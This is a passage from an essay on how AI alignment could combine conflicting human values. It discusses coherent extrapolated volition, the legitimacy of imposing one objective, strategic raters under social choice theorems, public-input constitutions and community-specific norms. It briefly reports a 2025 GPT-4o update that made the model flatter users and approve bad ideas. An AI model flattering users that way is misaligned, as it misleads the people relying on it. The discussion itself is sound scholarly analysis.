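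Yudkowsky also defines three measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, and muddle is how much it contradicts itself. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. All three weaken the case for acting on a wish more than the case for heeding an objection. If there were an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

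Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect people's wishes to move closer together. Some disagreements come from factual mistakes or poor reasoning, and others from impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks hatreds cancel out, since two sides in a feud want opposite things, while goodwill adds up. Gandhi and Martin Luther King, for example, both wished everyone well, so their wishes supported each other.

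The same process could also drive people apart. A commenter discussing the forum post *CEV* argues that people's ideas of who they wish to be differ more than their everyday wants, so more extrapolation makes agreement harder. The commenter would find humanity's shared wishes first and extrapolate only those. Yudkowsky himself allows that extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person can increase spread, since someone unsure what kind of person to become will be unsure about much else.

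### Where wishes still conflict

Yudkowsky doesn't let the AI force an agreement. If the AI finds none and shuts down, the programmers may try a few reasonable definitions of what people want, for instance by changing how far the AI extrapolates. He would call them incompetent if they needed more than three attempts.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, supposes that nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips but that people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with pizza toppings, since people disagree about them.

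An AI can easily stay out of a disagreement about pizza toppings because each person can choose their own. The AI tutor can't stay out of the disagreement between the boy and his father in the same way, because if it does nothing, the boy gets the silence he wanted. Doing nothing favors whoever prefers the default outcome, and a superintelligence that declined to act on disputed questions would have the same effect on a much larger scale.

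Arbital's advice for helping two people who want different juices is to find one that both like. If there is none, the AI should look for a juice that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and perhaps flip a coin to decide who gets their way. This is sensible, but it is still a small rule for aggregating preferences, and it requires judging how much each person minds.

Minorities also have less protection than the rules about agreement suggest. Yudkowsky's essay first proposes rules that let a strong minority block a weak majority, but later demotes them. He decides that a side that wins by a large enough margin should be able to rewrite the whole process, since a requirement to compromise would be almost impossible to remove if removing it took a compromise. He also considers a case where 80 percent of humanity, even after extrapolation, would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent.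 He calls this a real possibility and refuses to rule it out with a bill of rights, because then the programmers would be deciding for humanity. He says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. His main safeguard is a possible "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it.

Arbital adds another check. The extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, determine whether the result for humanity is approved or rejected. After a rejection, the AI tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. A second rejection leads to a shutdown. The check protects no minority other than the people who built the AI.

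Bargaining is another way to settle the disagreements that remain. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, delegates for different views negotiate, and if they fail to agree, a delegate chosen at random decides everything. Arbital reports an objection by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. Even if every other delegate would choose the best future, the random draw is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99 percent. They would rather get nothing, so the 1 percent could demand all the resources in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky accepts the objection. As with Nash welfare, the outcome depends heavily on what happens if negotiations fail.

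### Disagreement as error and as conflict

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the expectation that better information would end disagreement about values. They trace it to an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would reach the same correct beliefs, values or plans. They call the axiom "optional and doubtful", and propose an appropriateness framework in which AI follows the norms of each context and community.

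Their argument uses a contrast from the blogger Scott Alexander. "Mistake theory" holds that people disagree because somebody has reasoned badly or lacks information. "Conflict theory", as Leibo and colleagues use the term, holds that people also disagree because their interests, histories and ways of life differ. A mistake theorist would expect the boy and his father to agree once they knew how dangerous the bullying was. A conflict theorist would say that the two could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether a fifteen-year-old may keep secrets from his parents.

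A consistent theory of AI safety can do without the axiom, just as a consistent geometry can do without Euclid's parallel postulate, but that is no reason to think the axiom false. Leibo and colleagues doubt it on empirical grounds. They point to disagreements that have persisted despite more education, information and time to think, and to ideas of fairness that differ across societies, such as equal shares, shares according to need or effort, and shares that respect a traditional hierarchy. They accept that better information can resolve some disagreements, but object to assuming that it can resolve them all. Rawls likewise thought that free people who reason well would continue to hold different views of the good life.

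They go further than most conflict theorists by denying that people must converge even on facts. Communities accept different things as evidence, such as a repeatable test, a sacred text or the word of an elder. If that is right, "knew more" is not a neutral condition, because the AI has to decide what counts as knowledge before it can give people more of it. This objection is weak in Fred's case, since he can open the box, but stronger for someone whose wishes depend on a religious belief. If the AI removed that belief as a mistake, it would extrapolate a very different person, and the believer would probably object to calling the result "my volition".

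### Full agreement or only an overlap

Yudkowsky's proposal does not include the axiom, taken literally. He thinks it "quite unlikely" that there is a grand unifying theory of morality to discover, and he wants the AI to keep options open where people's wishes diverge. One reader raised this with Leibo and colleagues, objecting that people's values can differ without limit and that the AI would act only where those values happened to agree.

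Leibo answered that nobody can measure this agreement from a neutral position. He relied on the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thin" moral principles, which many cultures share, and "thick" ones, which belong to a particular way of life. People learn both kinds together and face the same disapproval for breaking either, so they can't easily tell which of their own values are universal. Designers who looked for what humanity agrees on might therefore find their own culture's values instead. Leibo granted that this is more a problem for practical versions of the proposal than for the abstract idea, but he thought every practical version would have it.

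This is a serious objection, but it concerns measurement more than convergence, since it would apply even if everyone's improved wishes overlapped a great deal. It also shows that overlap is not enough, because different reasonable ways of extrapolating must find roughly the same overlap, or the designers' choice of method will decide the result. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be several stable end points and that programmers' choices could have a huge influence. According to a comment on Arbital's page, a designer could give equal weight to every living person, everyone who has ever lived, or every creature with wishes to extrapolate, or could weight people by their present influence. The commenter doubts that any of these is obvious enough for everyone to settle on, and notes that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation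 the project needs.

Partial agreement may still achieve a lot. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes two routes to a very good future. Either most people come to hold roughly the right moral view and act on it, or only some do and trade and compromise settle the rest. The paper treats the second as more likely. Trade can help even people who never agree. For example, a group that cares most about wilderness and another that cares most about cities can each give up what matters less to them. But the terms depend on what each group controls at the start, so a group's bargaining power affects how much weight its values get.

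### Present agreement across societies

No experiment can show what people would want after ideal reflection. Surveys can measure how much people agree now, which at least indicates how much their values would have to change on reflection for them to agree.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, used an online game to collect about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each question described a self-driving car that could not avoid killing one of two groups, and the player chose which group to spare. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

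The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how similar their answers were and found three broad clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America. The preference for sparing humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster.

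Many of these differences are more in the strength of a preference than in its direction. They matter a great deal to a weighted sum, which has to set an exchange rate between age and number of lives, but less to a system that acts only on broad agreement. The players were volunteers with internet access who gave quick answers without learning anything new or hearing an argument. A mistake theorist and a conflict theorist could both have predicted the results.

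The best evidence for an overlap in values comes from anthropology. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of behavior: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property. They found 962 judgments, 961 of them positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a sign of dominance.

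The study found impressive agreement about what is good, but it did not measure which good should take priority when two conflict. The father can appeal to deference, and the boy to the trust between pupil and tutor, without either denying that the other's value matters. The findings therefore support a short list of things that an AI should promote or protect everywhere, other things being equal, but they give less support to the hope that people would agree on hard cases.

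### Learning and discussion

More educated people do not always agree more, though we might expect them to if disagreement were mostly error. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with Greater Science Literacy and Education Have More Polarized Beliefs on Controversial Science Topics*, analyzed data from a nationally representative American survey. On stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, beliefs differed more sharply along political or religious lines among people with more education and scientific knowledge. They found little polarization of this kind on nanotechnology or genetically modified food.

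These results are a problem for anyone who expects general knowledge to bring people into agreement, but they don't show that education caused the gap. People who stay in school longer differ from others in many ways. A degree also doesn't give someone all the relevant facts about climate change, and having those facts is closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind.

More specific information can have a different effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 Americans explain a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss their evidence with a language model. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This supports the idea that people change their minds when someone answers their own reasons, but the study tested beliefs about facts, not values,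 and many participants kept some of their original belief.

Deliberation experiments come closer to testing whether better information would end disagreement about values. For *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Participants read balanced briefing material, talked in mixed groups and questioned experts. Compared with a control group, Republicans and Democrats moved considerably closer together on policy and felt less hostile toward each other.

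Whether discussion reduces disagreement seems to depend on who takes part. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together about 60 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups drawn from only one city. Members of each group came to agree more with one another, but the gap between the cities grew. An AI that extrapolates how people would have "grown up farther together" must therefore make assumptions about who talks to whom, and different assumptions could lead to agreement or to deeper division.

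In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used AI to guide the discussion. Small groups in the United Kingdom gave written opinions on a political question. The system, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafted statements that the group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them and combined the predictions with a voting rule. Members criticized the winning statement, and the system revised it. Across trials with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views often moved closer together.

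The trials are encouraging evidence that a good mediator can find considerable agreement. But people can endorse a carefully worded statement and still disagree about what to do. Better discussion made aggregation easier, but the system still needed a voting rule because its users' rankings differed.

Similar methods have since produced agreement in a much harsher conflict. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders*, worked with about 138 people between April and July 2024. The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84 percent of participants on each side supported. Yudkowsky's theory predicts agreement among people who wish both sides well, and these participants had already chosen to work for peace. A few months of discussion among peacebuilders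 can't show whether their opponents at home would join them after enough time and information.

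## The political costs of imposing one aggregation

Discussion and better information can narrow disagreements about values, but some will probably remain when an AI system has to act. Even if the company behind the AI tutor weighted the boy's and his father's utilities in a way a careful utilitarian would defend, the father could still ask who gave the company the right to decide how much his worry counts.

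This objection comes mainly from Rawls and doesn't depend on any impossibility theorem. Rawls called lasting disagreement among people who reason well "the fact of reasonable pluralism", and Gabriel (2020) applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*.

1. Reasonable people will go on disagreeing about morality and the good life.
2. Anyone who exercises power over such people must be able to justify it to them on terms they could accept.
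3. Any single weighting of values favors some reasonable views over others.
4. Whoever builds such a weighting into a powerful system therefore exercises power that they cannot justify to everyone subject to it.

### Whether the premises hold

The evidence that disagreement would outlast better information is mixed, but Gabriel's version of the argument requires only that people disagree while the AI is making decisions. Even someone who discovered the true moral theory would be unlikely to convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building the theory into a powerful AI would impose it on people who saw no good reason to accept it. Gabriel warns that this could lead to domination. Designers who divide their confidence among several moral theories face the same difficulty, since other reasonable people would divide theirs differently.

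The demand for justification is more plausible for a state, which can use force and which people can't easily leave, than for a chatbot that anyone can close. Gabriel accepts that legitimacy may not be a concern for less powerful systems, but thinks that systems that make decisions for a whole country or the world may need people's actual endorsement. The tutor falls somewhere in between, because the school chose it and a family that objects can complain but can't easily avoid it.

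Some people also reject the demand itself. Utilitarians think good results justify power, and some religious believers think divine law does. If these people are reasonable, the second premise fails its own test, because they could not accept it. If "reasonable" covers only people who already accept the premise, its opponents are unreasonable by definition. Rawls's followers usually choose the second option and say that being reasonable includes a willingness to live with others on fair terms. That is a moral commitment, not a neutral starting point, though most people who believe in democracy probably share it.

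The third premise is true, and the choice of an objective function may favor some views before anyone sets a weight. Gabriel points out that reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize total reward over time, which resembles utilitarianism. Rights that no total may override are harder to fit in, as is the view that people only need enough of certain goods. But every rule favors some views, and if that were enough to make a rule illegitimate, no law would be legitimate. A rule that the tutor must keep every confidence favors the boy, for example, and a traffic law favors people who value safety over speed.

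Rawls answered that people with different outlooks can accept the same principles for different reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. An objective function could also meet this standard if people endorsed it or the procedure that produced it. The argument is therefore a good objection to imposing an aggregation on people who never authorized it, but it doesn't rule out aggregation itself.

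### Procedures that could authorize an objective

Gabriel considers three ways to choose principles for AI fairly. One is to look for an existing overlapping consensus, and human rights are the most promising candidate. African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them. Rights against violence have wide support but rule out only some actions, while fewer people accept the rights to goods such as health care that would give a designer more guidance. For the tutor, a child's privacy and a parent's responsibility both have a claim to protection, so a list of rights would not settle the case.

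Agreement on more specific principles can be shallow. Gabriel cites a 2019 review in which Anna Jobin and colleagues examined 84 documents on AI ethics and found that they largely agreed on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. The documents differed on what these words meant and how to apply them. Private industry had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation.

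Another procedure is Rawls's veil of ignorance. The people behind it don't know their own moral beliefs, so they can't choose principles that favor those beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and would forbid actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The veil is a useful test of fairness, but nobody has actually agreed to anything behind it. Harsanyi derived the principle of maximizing average utility from a similar thought experiment, so a designer can get a different objective by changing the details.

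The remaining procedure is democratic. People could discuss and vote on the principles that govern a system, leaving narrower rules to others. Unlike a good argument, a vote can show that people have endorsed the principles as well as that the principles are justified. But someone has to decide who votes, on what and by which rule, and the paradoxes of social choice may arise again at that stage. Gabriel accepts that no procedure will be perfect but thinks public debate could still show which proposals have the most support.

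### Minorities that lose everywhere

In a democracy, a group that loses one vote can win another. It may belong to the majority on a different issue, trade votes with other groups, or govern its own town. A single objective function for all of an AI system's decisions can remove these opportunities. Suppose 60 percent of people take one side on each of a thousand questions, the other 40 percent take the opposite side, and the function always follows the majority. The minority then loses on every question, including those it cares about far more than the majority does.

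This happens because the function counts how many people prefer each option. A sum of utilities can favor the minority instead. If 40 of every hundred people would each gain three units from winning a question and the other 60 would each lose one, the minority wins by 120 to 60. A utilitarian can therefore say that majority rule is at fault. But standard reward learning loses most of the information about how strongly people feel, so this defense applies better to an ideal sum of utilities than to current training.

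Raters can also fail to notice a harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of annotators who mostly don't recognize sexually demeaning images or antisemitic tropes as harmful. A system trained on their judgments would repeat the mistake wherever people used it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more influence to the people most affected by such material, who often know more about its consequences, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. An objective function could include either change, but a designer would have to decide which objections deserve the extra weight.

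Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies, then calculated how each would fare under different ways of combining those preferences. Maximizing total welfare, standard RLHF, and following a randomly chosen person's preferences each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen replies at random. A limit on how much anyone could lose protected these people, but average welfare fell as the limit became stricter, because protecting a small number of people greatly reduced everyone else's welfare. These effects were calculated using a model of welfare, not observed in users, but they suggest that a designer can protect minorities within a single objective if the other users are willing to accept lower welfare.

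### Power over the weights

Whoever maintains an objective function can change many decisions at once. In the tutor's case, urging the boy to talk to an adult has the highest total if he and his father have equal weight. If the company raises the father's weight from 1 to 1.2, the totals become 1 for silence, 1.16 for urging and 1.2 for telling. From the day of the update, the tutor would report every confidence like the boy's in every school that uses it, without any pupil or parent having seen a rule change.

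This kind of power already exists. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users complained that it had begun to flatter them and approve of bad ideas. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. It withdrew the update within days. One company had changed how a model treated a huge number of people, and complaints were enough to reverse the change because the company could still replace the model and wanted to.

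People may be unable to correct a more powerful AI system. Russell's design would keep learning what people want, so it could follow changes in their preferences, but not necessarily in how they think one person's preferences should be weighed against another's. Gabriel gives a reason to keep that weighting open to change too. Past societies accepted serious injustices that we now condemn, and we are probably making similar mistakes, so tying AI closely to present morality would risk making those mistakes harder to correct. This argument uses history to judge systems that don't exist yet. It counts against any objective that nobody can revise, including one that a large majority chose.

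### Resistance and distrust

Leibo and colleagues predict that "one-size-fits-all" alignment will provoke resistance, erode trust and destabilize institutions. They expect a system that applies one community's norms everywhere to seem rude, illogical or hostile elsewhere. Public anger could then lead to poorly designed regulation and make it harder for countries to cooperate on the dangers of advanced AI. Each step is plausible, but they base the prediction on argument and research about human societies, not on observed reactions to AI systems.

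The closest observed case may be school grading in England in 2020. After the pandemic forced the government to cancel exams, the regulator, Ofqual, used a single formula to set grades for the whole country. The formula lowered almost 40 percent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested, and within days the government dropped the formula and used the teachers' grades. The comparison with AI alignment is loose, because the formula estimated achievement and did not combine people's values. Many students also objected that it based their grades on their schools' past results, which is a complaint about accuracy. Still, people who had tolerated unequal grades for years protested when one formula set them all at once.

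Leibo and colleagues also give reasons to expect less resistance. They note that people often obey rules they dislike because they accept the procedure behind them, fear punishment, benefit from the system or are used to it. The losing party in a lawsuit may accept the judge's ruling while disagreeing with all of it. People might accept an objective function in the same way, especially if most of them found it useful. Resistance would probably depend more on whether people had a way to appeal than on whether there was a single function.

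### Who would build an impartial optimizer

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that nobody in a position to build a machine that serves everyone's preferences impartially has an incentive to do so. Even companies with a public-spirited mission must obey the laws of particular countries and raise capital from investors who expect a return. Such a project would also concentrate enormous power, and given the history of central planning, they expect a "tyranny of creator values" instead of impartial benevolence.

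The claim about incentives is strongest for a machine that would govern the world, because a state that could build one would be unlikely to give foreigners and its own citizens equal weight. It is weaker for commercial products, because a company that wants many customers has reason to please people who disagree. Rival states might also agree on a shared objective if the alternative was an arms race, as Critch hoped. But richer customers and more powerful states would probably get more weight. The incentives therefore make an impartial objective unlikely but not a single objective, which is arguably worse than making both unlikely.

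None of this shows that an impartial optimizer would be bad if someone built it. The same argument also creates a problem for the alternatives, because a developer that won't weigh everyone equally may also break norms it negotiated with weaker parties. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that negotiated norms require less benevolence because each party can gain from them.

### Raters who misreport their preferences

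People who know that their answers will shape a powerful system have a reason to answer strategically. A rule for combining their answers is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a rule always selects one winner without using chance, people may hold any ranking, and at least three options can win, then the rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed person's favorite always wins.

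In each row of the table, two of the 23 raters from the earlier example manipulate the outcome, replacing an honest result they dislike with one they prefer.

| Counting method | Honest winner | What two raters do | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | B | Two who rank C, A, B vote for A | A |
| Borda count | C | Two who rank B, C, A report B, A, C | B |
| Instant runoff | A | Two who rank B, C, A report C, B, A | C |

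If the vote were slightly closer, one rater would be enough.

The theorem does not apply under some restrictions on preferences. Conitzer and colleagues describe three evaluators who rate a reply from 0 to 10 and think it deserves a 3, a 6 and a 6. If the developer takes the average, honest ratings give 5, but the first evaluator can lower the result to 4, closer to the 3 they want, by reporting 0. If the developer takes the median, the result stays at 6 whatever the first evaluator reports. The median is strategyproof as long as each person only wants the final rating to be as close as possible to their own.

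Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one dishonest rater can ruin the result of an existing method that trains a policy to maximize estimated total welfare. In their example, the rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and pretends to care a great deal about a feature of the replies that matters to nobody. The exaggeration gives that rater great influence over the policy, and in the worst case almost all the achievable welfare is lost.

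Making an aggregation method strategyproof, so that no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, can greatly reduce average welfare. A proof using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. Suppose each of ten raters has a favorite reply that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise reply is worth 0.99 to all ten. If one rater decides, they choose their favorite, and the average is 0.1 instead of 0.99. A rule that only chooses between two fixed replies is also strategyproof, but both replies may be worthless to everybody. More data doesn't help, because the loss comes from the rule and not from errors in estimating what people want.

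Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on the median. The developer estimates how much each rater values each feature of a reply, takes the median for each feature, and chooses a policy using cautious estimates. Raters can still gain a little by lying, but the gain shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons. With enough raters and comparisons, the policy also approaches the best one. The proof assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others, which is a strong assumption for text because a more detailed reply is usually longer.

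Results from 2026 suggest that random choice can do better than the worst case implies. A random dictatorship picks one person by lot and follows that person's preferences. It is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are picked, and then honesty gets them what they want. Gibbard proved in 1977 that if people can have any preferences over the outcomes, a rule that uses chance and respects unanimity is strategyproof only if it is a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that their assumption of linear preferences makes other rules possible. For example, a developer can settle each question by a separate vote that records only which reply each person prefers, so exaggerating has no effect.

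They also prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare. This happens when a few people care intensely about something that nearly everyone else slightly opposes, because the person chosen will almost always be one of the opponents. Preferences in their four datasets didn't have this pattern, and the loss was limited. In the data on kidneys and donated food, people differed mostly in how strongly they felt, not in what they wanted.

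Wojtowicz and colleagues find that standard RLHF can be strategyproof. If the training questions resemble the ones users ask, it has the same expected effect as choosing a random rater for each question and copying that rater's answer. If honest raters would also always choose the reply they prefer, they gain nothing by lying. By contrast, the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticize estimate strengths of preference, which raters can exaggerate. The strategyproofness result also applies to a model that gives each reply about as often as raters chose it. A developer who pushes the model toward the highest-scoring reply can't rely on that result, because the scores follow the Borda count, which two of the 23 raters could manipulate.

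These theorems show when raters could gain by lying, but not how often they lie. A contractor who earns a few cents per comparison has little reason to organize a campaign of false ratings. Political groups would have a much stronger reason if the ratings determined how a system used by millions of people behaved. In 2016, users with nothing to gain but amusement taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abusive messages, and the company withdrew it within a day.

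### Hidden weights and published ones

Defenders of an explicit objective reply that developers already impose a weighting. Conitzer and colleagues describe the pooling of ratings in RLHF as "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". They propose that several people rank the same replies and that the developer combine the rankings before training, using a named rule that others could examine. They also expect a system that takes more people's views into account to win broader support.

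The hidden weighting begins with the choice of raters. According to Mishra, about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, probably because labor costs less there. Nobody defended this as a fair way to represent the people who use the model. A critic who objects to an explicit formula should therefore object at least as much to this arrangement. Mishra would put the voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model to outsiders. He also suggests all developers could agree on one rule, but admits it isn't obvious how they would choose it.

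Publishing the rule makes a vote easier to manipulate, because people know how it will be counted. Conitzer and colleagues note that people may vote less strategically when they don't know the rule or other people's preferences. But they compare relying on this ignorance to relying on secrecy for computer security, which often fails. A developer who wants to publish the rule would do better to choose one that rewards lying as little as possible.

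The reply works against anyone who thinks today's systems avoid aggregation. It is a weaker answer to the father, who can read a published weight but can't change it. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing weights and limits gives power to whoever chooses them, and they treat who should choose as a governance question.

### Counting political costs as losses of welfare

A utilitarian can also say that the calculation already includes political costs. If people resent a system, fear it or riot against it, their welfare falls, and the objective function includes that loss. A function that caused enough distress would not maximize total welfare, so the machine would choose something else.

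Counting political harms in the objective function works for resistance and distrust, which make people's lives worse, but it works less well for legitimacy. Suppose a decision gives nine million people one unit of welfare each and takes two units each from a million others, who resent having had no say. Total welfare rises by seven million units, so an AI maximizing it goes ahead. The objectors wanted a say in the decision, including in how much their resentment should count, but the AI only treats that resentment as a loss that others' gains can outweigh. The AI could also reduce the measured loss by hiding how it makes decisions, which would make its rule less legitimate.

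A better utilitarian reply separates the standard for judging outcomes from the procedure for making decisions, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also do. Someone can believe that total welfare is the right standard and still think that a machine told to maximize it would cause disaster, because the weights were wrong or its owners abused it. That person would judge constitutions, courts and elections by their effects on welfare, and might favor strict limits on any optimizer. Someone who holds this view takes the political costs seriously, but has given up the proposal to build the single objective into the machine.

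### Asking the public

If public endorsement confers legitimacy, a developer could ask the public to write the principles. The best-known attempt is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. In 2023, about 1,000 American adults used the online platform Polis to propose 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the proposals with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it.

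Participants agreed on most statements, although the software sorted people into two groups with different opinions. About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's, and the public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's, on a test covering nine characteristics such as age and religion. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked with them found them equally helpful and harmless.

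The exercise was less successful as a test of legitimacy. The researchers kept statements that both groups supported, so the public constitution left out the ones that divided them, including one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A model still has to act when the two conflict, and what it does then depends on its training, without the public's input. The participants also had no power over Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said that it had taken one principle, about respect for people with disabilities, from this research.

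OpenAI has run similar exercises. Its *Democratic Inputs to AI* program gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public. In its 2024 report on the program, the company said that public opinion could change often, that people without good internet access were hard to reach, and that seeking consensus could conflict with representing diverse views. For *Collective Alignment* (2025), it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge replies to sensitive questions and compared their judgments with its own rules. The two mostly agreed, and where they differed, OpenAI changed some rules and kept others.

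A sample of 1,000 people is large enough to estimate the average opinion of a country, but not to represent every minority among a company's users. Authority is a bigger problem than sample size, because in all of these exercises the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Such consultations can improve a system and reveal objections, but they don't amount to the endorsement Gabriel has in mind, because the public could not reject the result.

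### How developers' documents treat contested values

Anthropic published a constitution in 2026 that describes how its Claude models should behave. It asks them by default to give balanced information on questions where reasonable people disagree because of their values, such as the ethics of abortion, and not to volunteer their own opinions. It also tells them to state facts plainly when the evidence is clear. The *Model Spec*, which OpenAI revised several times in 2025, similarly asks its models to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly, but does not require them to treat serious violations of human rights as open to debate.

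Even-handed summaries of contested questions reduce the risk that a company will impose its opinions, since readers on both sides of the abortion debate, for example, can accept them. But the companies decide which questions are contested. People who think that abortion is plainly a human right, or plainly a killing, will see an even-handed summary as taking a position. Publishing the rule at least lets them find it and object to it, but doesn't show how heavily training weighed one instruction against another.

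Balance also works only when a model can answer by describing several views. If the bullied boy asks whether teenagers are entitled to keep secrets from their parents, the AI tutor can explain what different people think. But once he tells the tutor a secret of his own, it has to either keep the secret or pass it on.

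## Whether an AI can do without a single objective

A school can adopt a rule for what its tutor does with a boy's secret, such as keeping every confidence unless a child is in danger. The tutor then doesn't have to assign numbers to the boy's wishes and his father's. Several proposals would have AI systems in general use rules in this way, but they disagree about where the rules should come from.

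### Following the norms of each community

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) treats lasting disagreement as normal. It argues that societies hold together anyway because they have ways of settling conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate.

Some of this sense consists of explicit rules, such as laws. The rest is implicit, like the norm for how close to stand to someone in conversation, which nobody can state exactly. A designer can't write implicit norms into an objective function, but a model trained on human writing may learn them. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away a stray candy wrapper but keep a stray phone. In 2016, safety researchers expected this distinction to be hard to specify in a reward function. A language model can already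 identify which object is more likely to belong to someone, and its designer can simply tell it to act as a human janitor would.

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo and colleagues turn this idea into four design principles.

- Contextual grounding: the system gets information about its surroundings, such as people's roles, the region, local customs and even the time of day.
- Community customization: each community shapes the norms of the systems it uses, within limits set by the wider society.
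- Continual adaptation: the system keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval after its release.
- Polycentric governance: users, app developers, platforms and regulators each decide some matters, and their authority overlaps.

One company could train a general base model and maintain its basic safety guardrails, while other developers adapt copies of it for particular uses. Leibo and colleagues expect specialized copies to be more useful even if the general model is just as capable. A model that can't tell whether its user is in a library or a casino has to behave as if the user were in the library, so its replies become bland. A mildly offensive joke may be acceptable from an assistant for comedy writers but not from one that provides technical support.

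### One request in two settings

Suppose the boy sends the same message to two systems built on the same base model, his school's tutor and a helpline app run by a youth charity. He says that classmates keep hitting him and that he doesn't want his parents to know.

A guardrail makes both copies call for help if someone's life is in immediate danger, but nothing in the message suggests that. The tutor can identify its user as a fifteen-year-old pupil whose safety is the school's responsibility. Pupils, parents and teachers have agreed that it must report violence to the school counselor, after telling the pupil that it will. The helpline app can identify its user only as an anonymous teenager. The charity promises confidentiality, so the app keeps his secret and offers to help him plan a conversation with an adult he trusts. The school can change its rule if pupils stop confiding in the tutor.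 A child protection law could override both organizations.

Neither system compares the boy's utility with his father's, and both answers seem defensible. But the people who agreed on the school's rule did decide how far the father's wish to know should prevail. He had a say at the school but not at the charity, although he is affected just as much when the helpline doesn't tell him. Leibo and colleagues recognize that a community's norms often affect outsiders, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They leave such conflicts to courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise.

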